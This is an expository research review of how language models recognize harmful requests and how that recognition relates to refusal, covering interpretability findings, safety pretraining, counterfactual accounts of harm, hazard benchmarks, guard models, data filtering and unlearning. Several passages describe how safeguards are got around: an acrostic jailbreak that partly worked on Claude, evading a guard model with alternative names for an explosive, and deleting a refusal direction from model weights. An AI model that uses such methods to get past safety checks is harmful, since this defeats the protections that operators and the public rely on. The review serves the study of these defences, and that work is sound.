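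A usable harm signal seems to form well before safety training, though much later than the probe scores suggest. Safety training may explain why steering has a stronger effect after post-training, by making the model's refusals more sensitive to the existing harm signal. Alternatively, the steering direction itself may now include refusal as well as harm, because a chat model refuses most of the harmful prompts.

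Pushing towards harm could make the model refuse nearly everything, but pushing away from it lowered refusals only a little. Maruyama and Pace take this as a sign that harm is only one of the inputs to refusal, which is consistent with the large unidentified share in the interchange test.

The directions for the seven harm categories never merged into one. Those for violence, drugs, financial crime and non-violent crime stayed close together, while the one for privacy remained the furthest from the rest. Much of this arrangement was visible before any training, so some of it must reflect wording. Each direction was also computed by subtracting the same kind of harmless prompt, which makes the seven look more alike than they otherwise would. The largest single change came with supervised fine-tuning, as it did for the moral subspace, and brought privacy and hate speech somewhat closer to harm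 in general.

### Many specific harms and one general request

If pretraining leaves a model with separate representations of many harms, something has to combine them before they can trigger a common refusal. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found signs of this combining step in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. To trace which features tend to activate which others, they built a stand-in for the model whose MLP steps consist of 30 million features, most of which respond to something a person can name.

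Lindsey and colleagues examined the inputs to a general feature for harmful requests. These were often features for particular dangers, such as backdoors in computer systems. The specific features were active mostly on ordinary web-style text, whereas the general ones were active mostly when a user asked an assistant for something harmful. The general features in turn activated refusal features. Feature dictionaries trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features. The researchers suggest that a model learns about many kinds of harm in pretraining, and that fine-tuning then connects them to general "harmful request" features, which trigger refusal.

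This fits the OLMo-3 results well. The categories can stay separate, as Maruyama and Pace found, because a later feature can respond to any of them. Such a feature would also help explain why refusal looks more uniform across types of harm than recognition does.

A jailbreak that partly worked on Claude shows that a dangerous word alone is not enough to activate the general feature for harmful requests. The prompt hid "bomb" in the initials of four other words and asked how to make one. Claude spelled out the word letter by letter and began to give instructions, then stopped at the start of the next sentence. Features for bombs were active once Claude had written the word, but features for harmful requests were at most weakly active. When Lindsey and colleagues artificially activated a feature for *making* a bomb at that point, the harmful-request features became active and Claude could refuse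 at once. Activating features for bombs in general never raised the chance of refusal above 6%. In this case at least, the model had to combine the object with what the user wanted to do with it.

A request for an advertisement that recommends cleaning with bleach and ammonia requires a different kind of combination. Claude refuses to write one because the two produce a toxic gas when mixed, but it will advertise either one alone.

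The evidence for this account of training is indirect because Lindsey and colleagues studied the finished model, and a feature that is mostly active on web text may still have changed during fine-tuning. They present the account as a hypothesis and say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The features active on 200 varied harmful prompts also fell into several loose groups, so the route to refusal is probably more complicated than one general feature switching on.

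### Building refusal in from the start

Developers could try to teach models to refuse during pretraining instead of afterwards. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) tried this with 1.7-billion-parameter models. The researchers scored web pages for harmfulness and rewrote harmful ones to explain the dangers. They turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses, and then into moral lessons written like ordinary educational articles. They also inserted a special warning tag at random places in harmful text, making up about 5% of its length.

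The tag lets the model flag harm as it writes. At each step of a reply, a modified search procedure considers several possible continuations, estimates how likely the tag is to come right after each one, and discards the half with the highest probability. The model still recognizes the harm, but much of the refusal gate is now a rule in the software that runs the model.

After all the models had gone through the same kind of safety fine-tuning, nearly all attacks failed on every one of them. The differences appeared when the researchers fine-tuned them again on school mathematics, which contains nothing harmful but is known to erode safety training:

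| Pretraining data | Attacks that succeeded after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| With rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| With refusal conversations as well | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons as well | 20.0% |
| Full method, with tags and filtered replies | 8.4% |

Removing all harmful text from the pretraining data made the model less safe than leaving it in. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model never trained on harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it.

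They also tested adding the tags only during fine-tuning. After the mathematics training, about 8% of attacks succeeded when the tags had been in pretraining, compared with about 30% when pretraining was ordinary and the tags were added only during instruction tuning. The 8% appears to be the result for the full method, which also includes the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons. Those changes alone had brought the rate down to 20%. The comparison therefore shows that the full method resists attacks better than adding tags late, but not how much of the benefit comes from tagging early.

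In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, members of the same group (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) later varied when they introduced the safety data. They added it at the start, after 20% or after 60% of pretraining, and used only safe text before that point. A fourth model was trained only on safe text. They then trained linear probes to separate safe from harmful web text in each model. The probes did best when the safety data was present from the start, and the advantage was clearest when that data included the warning tags.

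The models with the cleanest separation didn't behave best in normal text generation, where models that started getting safety data after 20% or 60% of pretraining complied with the fewest harmful requests. An early start was best only with the filtered search, which uses the model's estimate of harm directly. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the safest starting point was about 20% of the way through pretraining for normal generation and the very beginning for filtered search.

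Here too, better harm recognition doesn't bring better refusal by itself, and the difference comes from the order of the training data. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need general language skills and world knowledge first, so that safety training can build on them rather than on shallow rules, but they haven't tested this explanation. Models that started seeing safety data earlier also saw more of it in total, though the amount alone can't explain why results peak at intermediate start times.

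Neither pretraining study establishes whether the resulting refusal mechanism is harder to remove deliberately. Fine-tuning on mathematics weakens refusal unintentionally, whereas an attacker with access to the weights can look for the refusal direction and delete it. A mechanism learned alongside everything else might be spread more widely through the network and so resist that attack, or it might still depend on one direction that an edit can remove.

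## Whether recognizing harm requires knowledge of the world

Removing one direction from a chat model can stop it from refusing and leave most of its other abilities intact. Harm recognition may be harder to detach, because judging whether an act would hurt someone seems to depend on knowing what the act would lead to. Three claims are easy to run together here:

- Judging harm requires knowledge of consequences.
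- A language model recognizes harm using the same internal representations that serve its other abilities.
- Nobody could build a harm recognizer that worked any other way.

A model's harm recognition could depend on knowledge of the world without drawing on the same stored knowledge the model uses to answer questions. For example, a model might store the fact that a gas is toxic twice, once for answering chemistry questions and once for detecting dangerous requests.

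### Four requests and three detectors

Suppose three detectors have to decide whether a request involves danger to someone. One is a list of alarming words such as "stab", "kill" and "bomb". Another is a small classifier that counts words and phrases, trained on a few thousand labeled requests. The last is a language model. In this made-up example, they might judge four requests as follows:

| Request | Word list | Small classifier | Language model |
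|---|---|---|---|
| How do I stab my neighbor? | Dangerous | Dangerous | Dangerous |
| How do I kill a Python process? | Dangerous (wrong) | Safe, if it has seen similar questions | Safe |
| Can I mix bleach with an ammonia cleaner to wash the floor? | Safe (wrong) | Safe (wrong), unless its examples cover it | Dangerous |
| How do I bake a cake? | Safe | Safe | Safe |

The violent request takes very little knowledge to judge because its wording is explicitly harmful. Many test sets consist largely of requests like this, which helps explain why word-count classifiers can nearly match probes on them. The Python question takes slightly more knowledge because the detector needs some indication that "kill" can mean stopping a program. A classifier could learn this from a few harmless examples about computers.

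The question about cleaners contains no alarming word, but it is dangerous because bleach and ammonia react to give off a toxic gas. Someone could add the combination to the word list, but the list would then include some knowledge of chemistry. It would also grow quickly, since two hundred household products form 19,900 pairs, or 497,500 pairs of names if each product has five names. A detector with knowledge of what the products contain and how the ingredients react can classify pairs that nobody has listed.

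The best reply to the question about mixing cleaners is a warning, and a model that gives one has recognized the danger without refusing. If the user instead asks for an advertisement recommending the mixture, the same knowledge of chemistry gives the model a reason to refuse, as Claude did in Lindsey and colleagues' study.

### Harm as a comparison with what would have happened

The counterfactual comparative account of harm, which philosophers widely use, explains why chemistry matters to the cleaner question. On this account, an event harms someone if they would have been better off without it. In *Harm*, Hanna (2015) states this in terms of possible worlds, so that an event is harmful overall if the person is better off in the closest possible world where it doesn't occur. A detector applying this account to the cleaner question needs the knowledge that mixing the two products would make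 the user ill and that washing the floor with one of them probably would not.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the account into a quantity. For an action with a known outcome, and with a small number of possible alternatives, the harm is

*h* = Σ P(alternative outcome) × max(0, *U*(alternative outcome) − *U*(actual outcome))

Here *U* measures how well off the person is, and the alternatives are what could have happened under a default action, such as giving no treatment. The probability of each alternative is conditional on what actually happened. Because of the max, only alternatives better than the actual outcome count towards harm.

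Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. For every 100 patients:

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who survive | 80 | 80 |
| Would have died untreated, but survive | 30 | 40 |
| Would have survived untreated, but die | 0 | 10 |

Both treatments save 30 more people than doing nothing, but only Treatment 2 kills patients who would otherwise have lived. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1 and Treatment 1 has an expected harm of zero. We can't infer this difference from survival rates, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) makes the same point about decision aids, whose harm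 can't be determined from observational data without further assumptions.

One familiar objection to the counterfactual account is that it counts some omissions as harms. If a friend decides not to give someone an expensive present, that person is worse off than they would have been, but the friend hasn't harmed them. Richens and colleagues avoid some of these cases by comparing each action with a default, but someone has to choose that default. The philosopher Adam Wingårdh makes a broader objection, summarized in LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026). He argues that in most standard cases of harm, it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harmful event nor true that they would not have been.

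Recognizing harm requires knowledge of the world whichever side of this argument is right. A rival definition that Richens and colleagues discuss depends on whether the outcome fell below a default level and whether another available action would have done better, so applying it also requires predicting the results of other actions. Even if harm were defined simply as causing someone pain or injury, recognizing it would require knowing that the gas injures people.

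But the account specifies only what makes a judgment of harm correct, not how a detector must arrive at it. The word list correctly labels the stabbing request without representing a victim, an injury or a world in which the stabbing didn't happen. The detector doesn't need that knowledge because the people who wrote the list already had it.

### Objectives that count only outcomes

In general, a list isn't enough because circumstances change. Richens and colleagues prove a result about this for systems that choose actions. They call an action strictly harmful if another action would serve the user at least as well on average and cause less harm. Treatment 2 is strictly harmful because Treatment 1 saves as many patients and kills none.

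A factual objective scores a choice only by the circumstances, the action and the outcome. Richens and colleagues compare such objectives with one that subtracts counterfactual harm:

*V* = *U* − *λh*

The number *λ* sets how much harm counts in *V*. As long as *λ* is above zero, a system that maximizes the expected value of *V* never picks a strictly harmful action. But for every factual objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes can make the system's best policy strictly harmful, even if the system retrains after the change.

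The proof assumes the counterfactual account and a default action. It covers one action at a time and assumes that no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome. The user must also care enough about outcomes that, among the default and at least two other actions, no action's worst result is better than another's best.

Refusal training usually has a factual objective, since it rewards a model according to how a person or another model rates its replies. The theorem therefore gives reason to expect that such training can fail when consequences change in ways the ratings didn't cover. It proves only that a damaging change exists, and such changes could be rare among the requests people make. The theorem also concerns what a system pursues, so a designer could satisfy it with a causal model stored anywhere, including in a separate program.

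### What robust decisions reveal about knowledge

A second theorem applies more directly to recognition. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that a decision-maker that performs well under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned how causes and effects are connected there. They prove this by changing the environment step by step and recording where the best decision switches.

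Suppose a detector has to label a mixture of bleach and an unidentified cleaner as dangerous or safe. Labeling it dangerous always costs 1, because warnings are a nuisance. Labeling it safe costs 100 if the mixture would give off gas. Let *p* be the chance that the cleaner contains ammonia and *q* the chance that gas forms if it does. The detector should label the mixture dangerous when

100 × *p* × *q* > 1

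An observer who raises *p* gradually and sees the label switch at *p* = 2% can work out that *q* is 50%, even though the detector never outputs *q*. With enough different changes, the observer can recover the whole network of causes that affect the payoff in the same way.

The exact result needs several conditions:

- The decision-maker chooses optimally under every mixture of "local" changes, each of which alters one variable without regard to the others.
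- It knows which change has occurred.
- Its decision doesn't affect the circumstances that determine its payoff.
- The best decision depends on the environment.

Even then, the result holds for almost all environments, except those where the probabilities happen to balance. If the decision-maker is only nearly optimal, its choices reveal an approximate causal model, whose error grows in proportion to the shortfall from optimal when that shortfall is small. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to make good decisions under such changes.

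A detector that only labels requests meets the third condition, since its label doesn't change how the cleaners react. A chat assistant fits less well, because its answer may determine whether the user mixes them. Later theorems cover agents whose actions change their surroundings. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent that can fully observe its environment and reach a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a model that predicts that environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment, and to agents that can handle only simpler combinations of goals.

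None of these theorems implies that a language model uses the same knowledge to recognize harm as it uses for other tasks. Richens and Everitt's result shows that an agent's decisions as a whole contain the information in a causal model, whatever the agent's architecture. It would hold equally for a network with separate chemistry knowledge used only to detect danger and for a network with one store of knowledge for everything.

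Current detectors also fall far short of the theorem's conditions. The probes that Schwarz tested, for example, confused harmful requests with harmless counterparts on the same topic. The theorem does not apply to a detector that works only on familiar requests, so such a detector may need only the cues that Wang and colleagues found.

There is also a gap between the two theorems, because perfect decisions under changing conditions don't guarantee everything that counterfactual harm requires. The causal model that Richens and Everitt recover predicts the effects of interventions. A model containing only treatment and survival would predict 80% survival for both Treatment 1 and Treatment 2, but it wouldn't show that one of them kills people who would have lived. Showing that takes a more detailed model of what happens to each patient.

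### Hazards that take expertise to see

Most tests of refusal use requests more like the stabbing request than the cleaner question. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *SoSBench*, tested hazards that are harder to recognize. They took dangerous substances and activities from government and international regulations, then replaced familiar names with alternatives such as chemical formulas, trade names and abbreviations. They used language models to help expand these into 3,000 harmful requests, 500 in each of six fields: biology, chemistry, medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology.

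GPT-4.1 rated how much expertise each request takes to understand and how much it takes to answer:

| Expertise needed | To understand the request | To answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Little, such as plain names for hazards | 28.0% | 8.9% |
| Some, such as formulas or undergraduate material | 62.2% | 34.3% |
| Professional or graduate level | 9.8% | 56.8% |

By this measure, 72% of the requests need at least some technical knowledge to understand. But recognizing a hazard usually takes much less expertise than using it. Someone who knows that a formula stands for an explosive can see the danger in a request to make it without knowing any of the steps. A model could therefore lose detailed instructions and still keep most of what it needs to recognize dangerous requests. The table may also overstate the need for technical knowledge, because the researchers built some requests from templates that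 already mention weapons or other obvious harm.

Models from 2025 often gave unsafe answers. With GPT-5 as the judge, GPT-4.1 violated safety policies on 50.3% of requests, DeepSeek-R1 on 84.9%, and Claude 4 Sonnet, when it reasoned before answering, on only 10.6%. The researchers kept only requests that could draw a harmful reply from at least one of three small models, so these rates don't apply to scientific questions in general.

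These rates include all harmful replies, whatever their cause, but two comparisons suggest that missing knowledge isn't the main problem. Six models with extra scientific training were generally no safer than general-purpose ones, and BioMistral, a model specialized in biology, answered 90.2% of the biology requests unsafely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave unsafe answers 42.7% of the time without reasoning and 14.1% with it. Reasoning adds no facts to a model's weights, so it must have helped the model either use what it already knew or act on it.

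Jiang and colleagues also checked whether models gave safe replies because they lacked the relevant knowledge. They asked five models whether they could answer harmless questions about the same scientific terms. The models usually answered yes, which suggests that most of their safe replies were deliberate refusals. But a yes is weak evidence that a model has knowledge of a substance, and the check didn't cover the unsafe replies.

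*SciHazard* (2026) extends this kind of test to 12 disciplines, including economics, law and sociology, and adds a set of harmless questions. The harmless questions matter because a model that refused every question containing a chemical formula would score perfectly on SoSBench, even though it had recognized only that the questions were about chemistry.

### Moving recognition into a guard model

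A developer can put harm recognition in a separate guard model, which reads each request, blocks dangerous ones and passes the rest to the chat model. The system would then refuse to advertise a mixture of bleach and ammonia even if the chat model couldn't tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A chat model's harm recognition therefore doesn't have to use the same components as its other abilities.

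Even when the guard is separate from the chat model, it will let the advertisement through unless it knows enough chemistry to recognize the danger of the gas. Llama Guard 3, for instance, is itself a language model, with its own knowledge from pretraining.

A guard model must recognize every description of an explosive that the chat model can act on, but it doesn't need the knowledge to make one. If the chat model recognizes six names for an explosive and the guard recognizes only two, a user can get past the guard with any of the other four.

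Jiang and colleagues compared several automated judges on replies to their scientific requests. The judges had to decide whether each reply was unsafe, and the researchers compared their verdicts with human labels:

| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 44.2% |
| WildGuard, a guard model | 62.0% |
| Search for refusal phrases | 63.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.0% |
| Llama Guard | 84.9% |
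| GPT-5 | 85.2% |

The phrase search uses no scientific knowledge, yet it beat two of the purpose-built tools because replies without a refusal were often unsafe in this sample. OpenAI's tool flagged very few replies, perhaps because its categories didn't cover these hazards. Llama Guard did about as well as GPT-5, a much more capable model, which suggests that judging these replies doesn't require the most advanced scientific knowledge. The comparison may somewhat favor Llama Guard, since the researchers used its labels to balance the sample. The judges also saw the replies, which can make a hazard much more obvious than the request alone.

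Knowledge can also be stored outside a neural network. A simple program could look up each product in a database of chemical safety sheets and flag dangerous combinations. It would handle the question about cleaning products well, but it couldn't judge a request for help with fraud.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a July 2026 entry on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, describes a way to confine dual-use knowledge, which has both beneficial and dangerous applications, to particular modules within a model that a developer can switch on or off. Switching off a module that holds biology knowledge would be a good test of how much recognizing a dangerous biology request and answering it rely on the same knowledge. If both depend on that module, the model would lose both abilities. If the model still recognizes the request as dangerous, the two abilities must draw on at least partly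 different knowledge.

### Filtering toxic text

Some earlier findings indirectly suggest that harm recognition and world knowledge share representations. Harm has nearly the same direction in several languages in Sarvam-30B, so the model probably recognizes it from a general representation of meaning. Refusal may need much less of that representation, since in OLMo-3 it seems to use one harm direction and little other moral content. A more direct test would be to change what a model learns and check whether its recognition of harm changes too.

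Developers often remove abusive or hateful text from pretraining data, which offers a natural experiment. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports a series of models with 1.5 billion parameters trained on differently filtered versions of C4, a large collection of web pages. The researchers measured how well each model identified toxic language on four test sets and how much toxic language it produced:

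| Training text | Share of C4 kept | Identifying toxicity | Producing toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic pages removed | 92% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| Everything | 100% | – | – |
| Moderate filter | 86% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Strictest filter | 61% | −5.2% | −52.1% |

The percentages are average changes relative to the model trained on everything. Even the strictest filter reduced toxicity identification only slightly, and far less than it reduced toxic output. Exposure to toxic language seems to help identification, because the model trained without the least toxic pages identified toxicity better even though it also had less text. Some of the loss from the strictest filter could still come from training on less text.

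In the same study, the researchers left out one kind of source at a time from another large dataset. Leaving out biomedical papers lowered a model's score on biomedical questions by 5.8%, but its score for identifying toxicity by only 0.2%. Leaving out academic papers made no difference to toxicity scores, while leaving out books lowered them by 1.3%. Identifying abusive language evidently takes little scientific knowledge, as we would expect for explicit harm from the four-request example. But these results don't show whether a model trained without such papers could still recognize a chemical hazard.

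Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained versions of OLMo-1B on the same amount of clean web text (C4) plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan text made up as much as about a quarter of the data. Because the amount of clean text stayed constant, a loss of ordinary knowledge couldn't explain differences between the models. Toxicity detection improved steadily with more 4chan text, while scores on a broad set of general knowledge exam questions improved only with moderate amounts.

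They also trained probes for toxicity on the model's attention heads. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model with the most 4chan text (95% interval 0.67 to 1.18), and more heads had especially high accuracy. The gain is small, and a toxicity probe may respond mostly to offensive vocabulary, which is common on 4chan.

Li and colleagues had expected an improvement because of how networks fit many concepts into a limited space. They define a concept's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept:

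*Eᵢ* = max |*vᵢ* · *vⱼ*|, over all *j* other than *i*

Each *v* is a direction of length one. In a toy network that had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions, the average overlap could not be lower than 0.43. The directions for patterns that were rare in training were more entangled than those for common patterns, and became less entangled as the researchers added examples of the rare patterns.

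A model that has seen little toxic text may represent toxicity along a direction that overlaps with unrelated concepts because many concepts are crowded into the same space. If the direction for toxicity overlapped with one for baseball, for example, that wouldn't mean the model uses its knowledge of baseball to identify insults. To show that harm recognition depends on particular knowledge, researchers would need to change that knowledge and see whether recognition fails in the cases that require it.

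### Removing hazardous knowledge

Unlearning is further training meant to remove specific knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon, from a finished model. It might seem to test whether recognizing harm requires such knowledge. If a model stopped recognizing dangerous biology requests after unlearning but still recognized violent ones, its recognition of the biology requests must have depended on the knowledge it lost.

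Jiang and colleagues ran SoSBench on two models before and after an unlearning method called RMU had removed hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security:

| Model | Unsafe biology answers | Unsafe chemistry answers | Unsafe answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 93.0% → 87.0% | 75.0% → 77.8% | 90.3% → 89.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 79.2% → 57.2% | 67.0% → 65.8% | 80.6% → 77.5% |

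Unsafe answers fell in biology, most clearly for Mixtral, but hardly changed in chemistry. These results don't establish whether either model still recognized the hazards, because a model that no longer knows the biology may give a vague or garbled reply, which counts as safe whether or not the model recognized the hazard. Losing recognition would tend to increase unsafe answers, while losing the ability to help would reduce them, so the two effects could cancel out.

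*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) shows how often a model's inability to answer can look like caution. The researchers examined 200 harmless replies in Chinese and Hindi from four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Only 40% were real refusals, while in 51.5% the model declined because of the language or failed to produce a usable answer. Larger models refused in most of the equivalent cases.

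The unlearning method RMU trains a model to disrupt its own activations on hazardous text and leave them alone on other text. To do this, the model still has to distinguish the two in some way, even if only by topic. Successful unlearning with RMU may therefore depend on a form of recognition instead of removing it.

A model may also retain knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, report that fine-tuning can quickly undo unlearning applied after pretraining, and that leaving the knowledge out of the pretraining data works better. They also pretrained a model on text with medical material filtered out, repeatedly pausing to train it against medical text. At one billion parameters, this model needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning on medical papers as a model trained only on the filtered text before it could predict such papers as well as a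 model trained on unfiltered text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes an earlier result in which a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on filtered data resisted harmful fine-tuning ten times better than the best safeguards added after pretraining.

Filtered models would be better subjects for a recognition test than unlearned models, because an unlearned model that still recognized hazards might have kept the knowledge. But unwanted material often appears inside otherwise harmless documents, so a filtered model may also know more than its developers intended.

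A suitable test would ask the filtered model and an ordinary one to classify openly violent requests, requests whose danger is clear only with medical knowledge, and harmless medical questions. If the filtered model did worse only at separating dangerous medical requests from harmless ones, recognition would depend on the missing knowledge. If it also did worse on violent requests, the filtering had probably damaged a more general ability. Glarou and Jaggi instead measured how hard the knowledge was to restore and what other abilities remained.

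### Understanding and refusal scored separately

*Safety for Whom?* (Han, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) scored recognition and refusal separately in models that process video and speech as well as text. Its dataset pairs each of 2,902 harmful requests with a short first-person video, as if the user were asking an assistant that sees through their smart glasses. People wrote 393 of the requests. A language model generated the rest, and human reviewers checked and revised them. In one request, the user asks for help secretly recording someone.

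The researchers recorded whether each of nine models refused a request, then asked it what the user wanted to do and whether that could cause harm. If the model answered yes, it also had to describe who would be affected, how, and with what result. GPT-4.1 compared these answers with reference answers. A model counted as understanding a request only if it identified the intended action and scored at least three out of five for its answer about the harm.

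| Model | Understood and refused | Understood but answered | Refused without understanding | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 72.9% | 9.9% | 11.2% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.1% | 35.6% | 7.2% | 22.1% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 30.0% | 17.7% | 15.6% | 36.7% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 16.8% | 23.5% | 15.8% | 43.9% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 15.5% | 35.6% | 7.2% | 41.7% |
| Baichuan 1.5 | 7.1% | 12.8% | 26.7% | 53.4% |
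| VITA-1.5 | 4.3% | 9.4% | 21.7% | 64.5% |

When asked about the secret recording, Gemini correctly described the harm to the other person's privacy but still suggested where to hide the camera. Baichuan refused, but judged the request harmless when the researchers asked. Together, the nine models refused 50.2% of the requests they understood and 24.4% of the others. Understanding therefore makes refusal more likely, though it is neither necessary nor sufficient.

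The effect of understanding a request on refusal varies between models. Gemini refused about half of the requests it understood and a quarter of those it didn't. Baichuan refused about 36% of those it understood and 33% of those it didn't, so its refusals were almost unrelated to whether it could explain the harm. Muse Spark refused 88% of the requests it understood and 65% of the few it didn't, perhaps because something in the wording was enough to trigger a refusal.

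A model that refuses without correctly explaining why may still have recognized harm. VITA-1.5 correctly identified the user's intended action in only a third of cases, so it may often have misheard the request or misread the video. A model may also represent harm in its activations without being able to describe it. But asking whether an action could cause harm may prompt a model to think of dangers it would have overlooked when simply answering. Because all the requests were harmful, a model could also get some credit by calling every request dangerous. Errors in GPT-4.1's scoring are a smaller concern, since human reviewers agreed well with it (balanced accuracy 0.894).

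The results also show why knowledge of consequences isn't enough to judge harm. Every model understood fewer requests when the person at risk was the user than when it was someone visible in the video. For Gemini, the figures were 46.8% and 84.4%. Models most often called the requests involving the user entirely harmless. Han and colleagues suggest that the models may treat a risk to oneself as a personal choice. If so, a model could correctly predict what would happen and still not call it harm, because it applies a different standard. In the formula for counterfactual harm, this would be a disagreement about *U*, how well off the person is, which more knowledge of causes wouldn't settle.

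### Whether better models recognize and refuse more

If harm recognition draws on general knowledge, more capable models should be better at it. Both commercial models that Han and colleagues tested understood more than 70% of the requests, while none of the seven open models understood much more than half. Within the Qwen2.5-Omni family, understanding rose from 31.2% in the three-billion-parameter model to 46.9% in the seven-billion-parameter model. The smaller model identified the user's intended action more often than the larger one (75.3% against 61.8%) but described the harm correctly less often (37.4% against 69.2%), so its weakness was in working out the consequences.

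Refusal follows capability less closely. MiniCPM-o 4.5 understood more requests than version 2.6 (51.1% against 40.3%) but refused fewer (22.7% against 32.6%). Across the nine models, the share of requests understood and the share refused had a correlation of about 0.71, but only about 0.40 without Muse Spark, which was highest on both. Nine models are too few for a precise estimate, and they differ in safety training as well as ability.

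SoSBench reports similarly mixed results for refusal as models get larger. In a family of DeepSeek reasoning models, the share of unsafe answers fell from 94.8% at 1.5 billion parameters to 87.8% at 70 billion. In Gemma 3, it stayed roughly level but rose slightly in the largest model. Jiang and colleagues suggest that larger models gain both knowledge and a stronger tendency to refuse, but not always at the same rate. A model that learns more chemistry without more safety training can get better at both recognizing dangerous requests and answering them.
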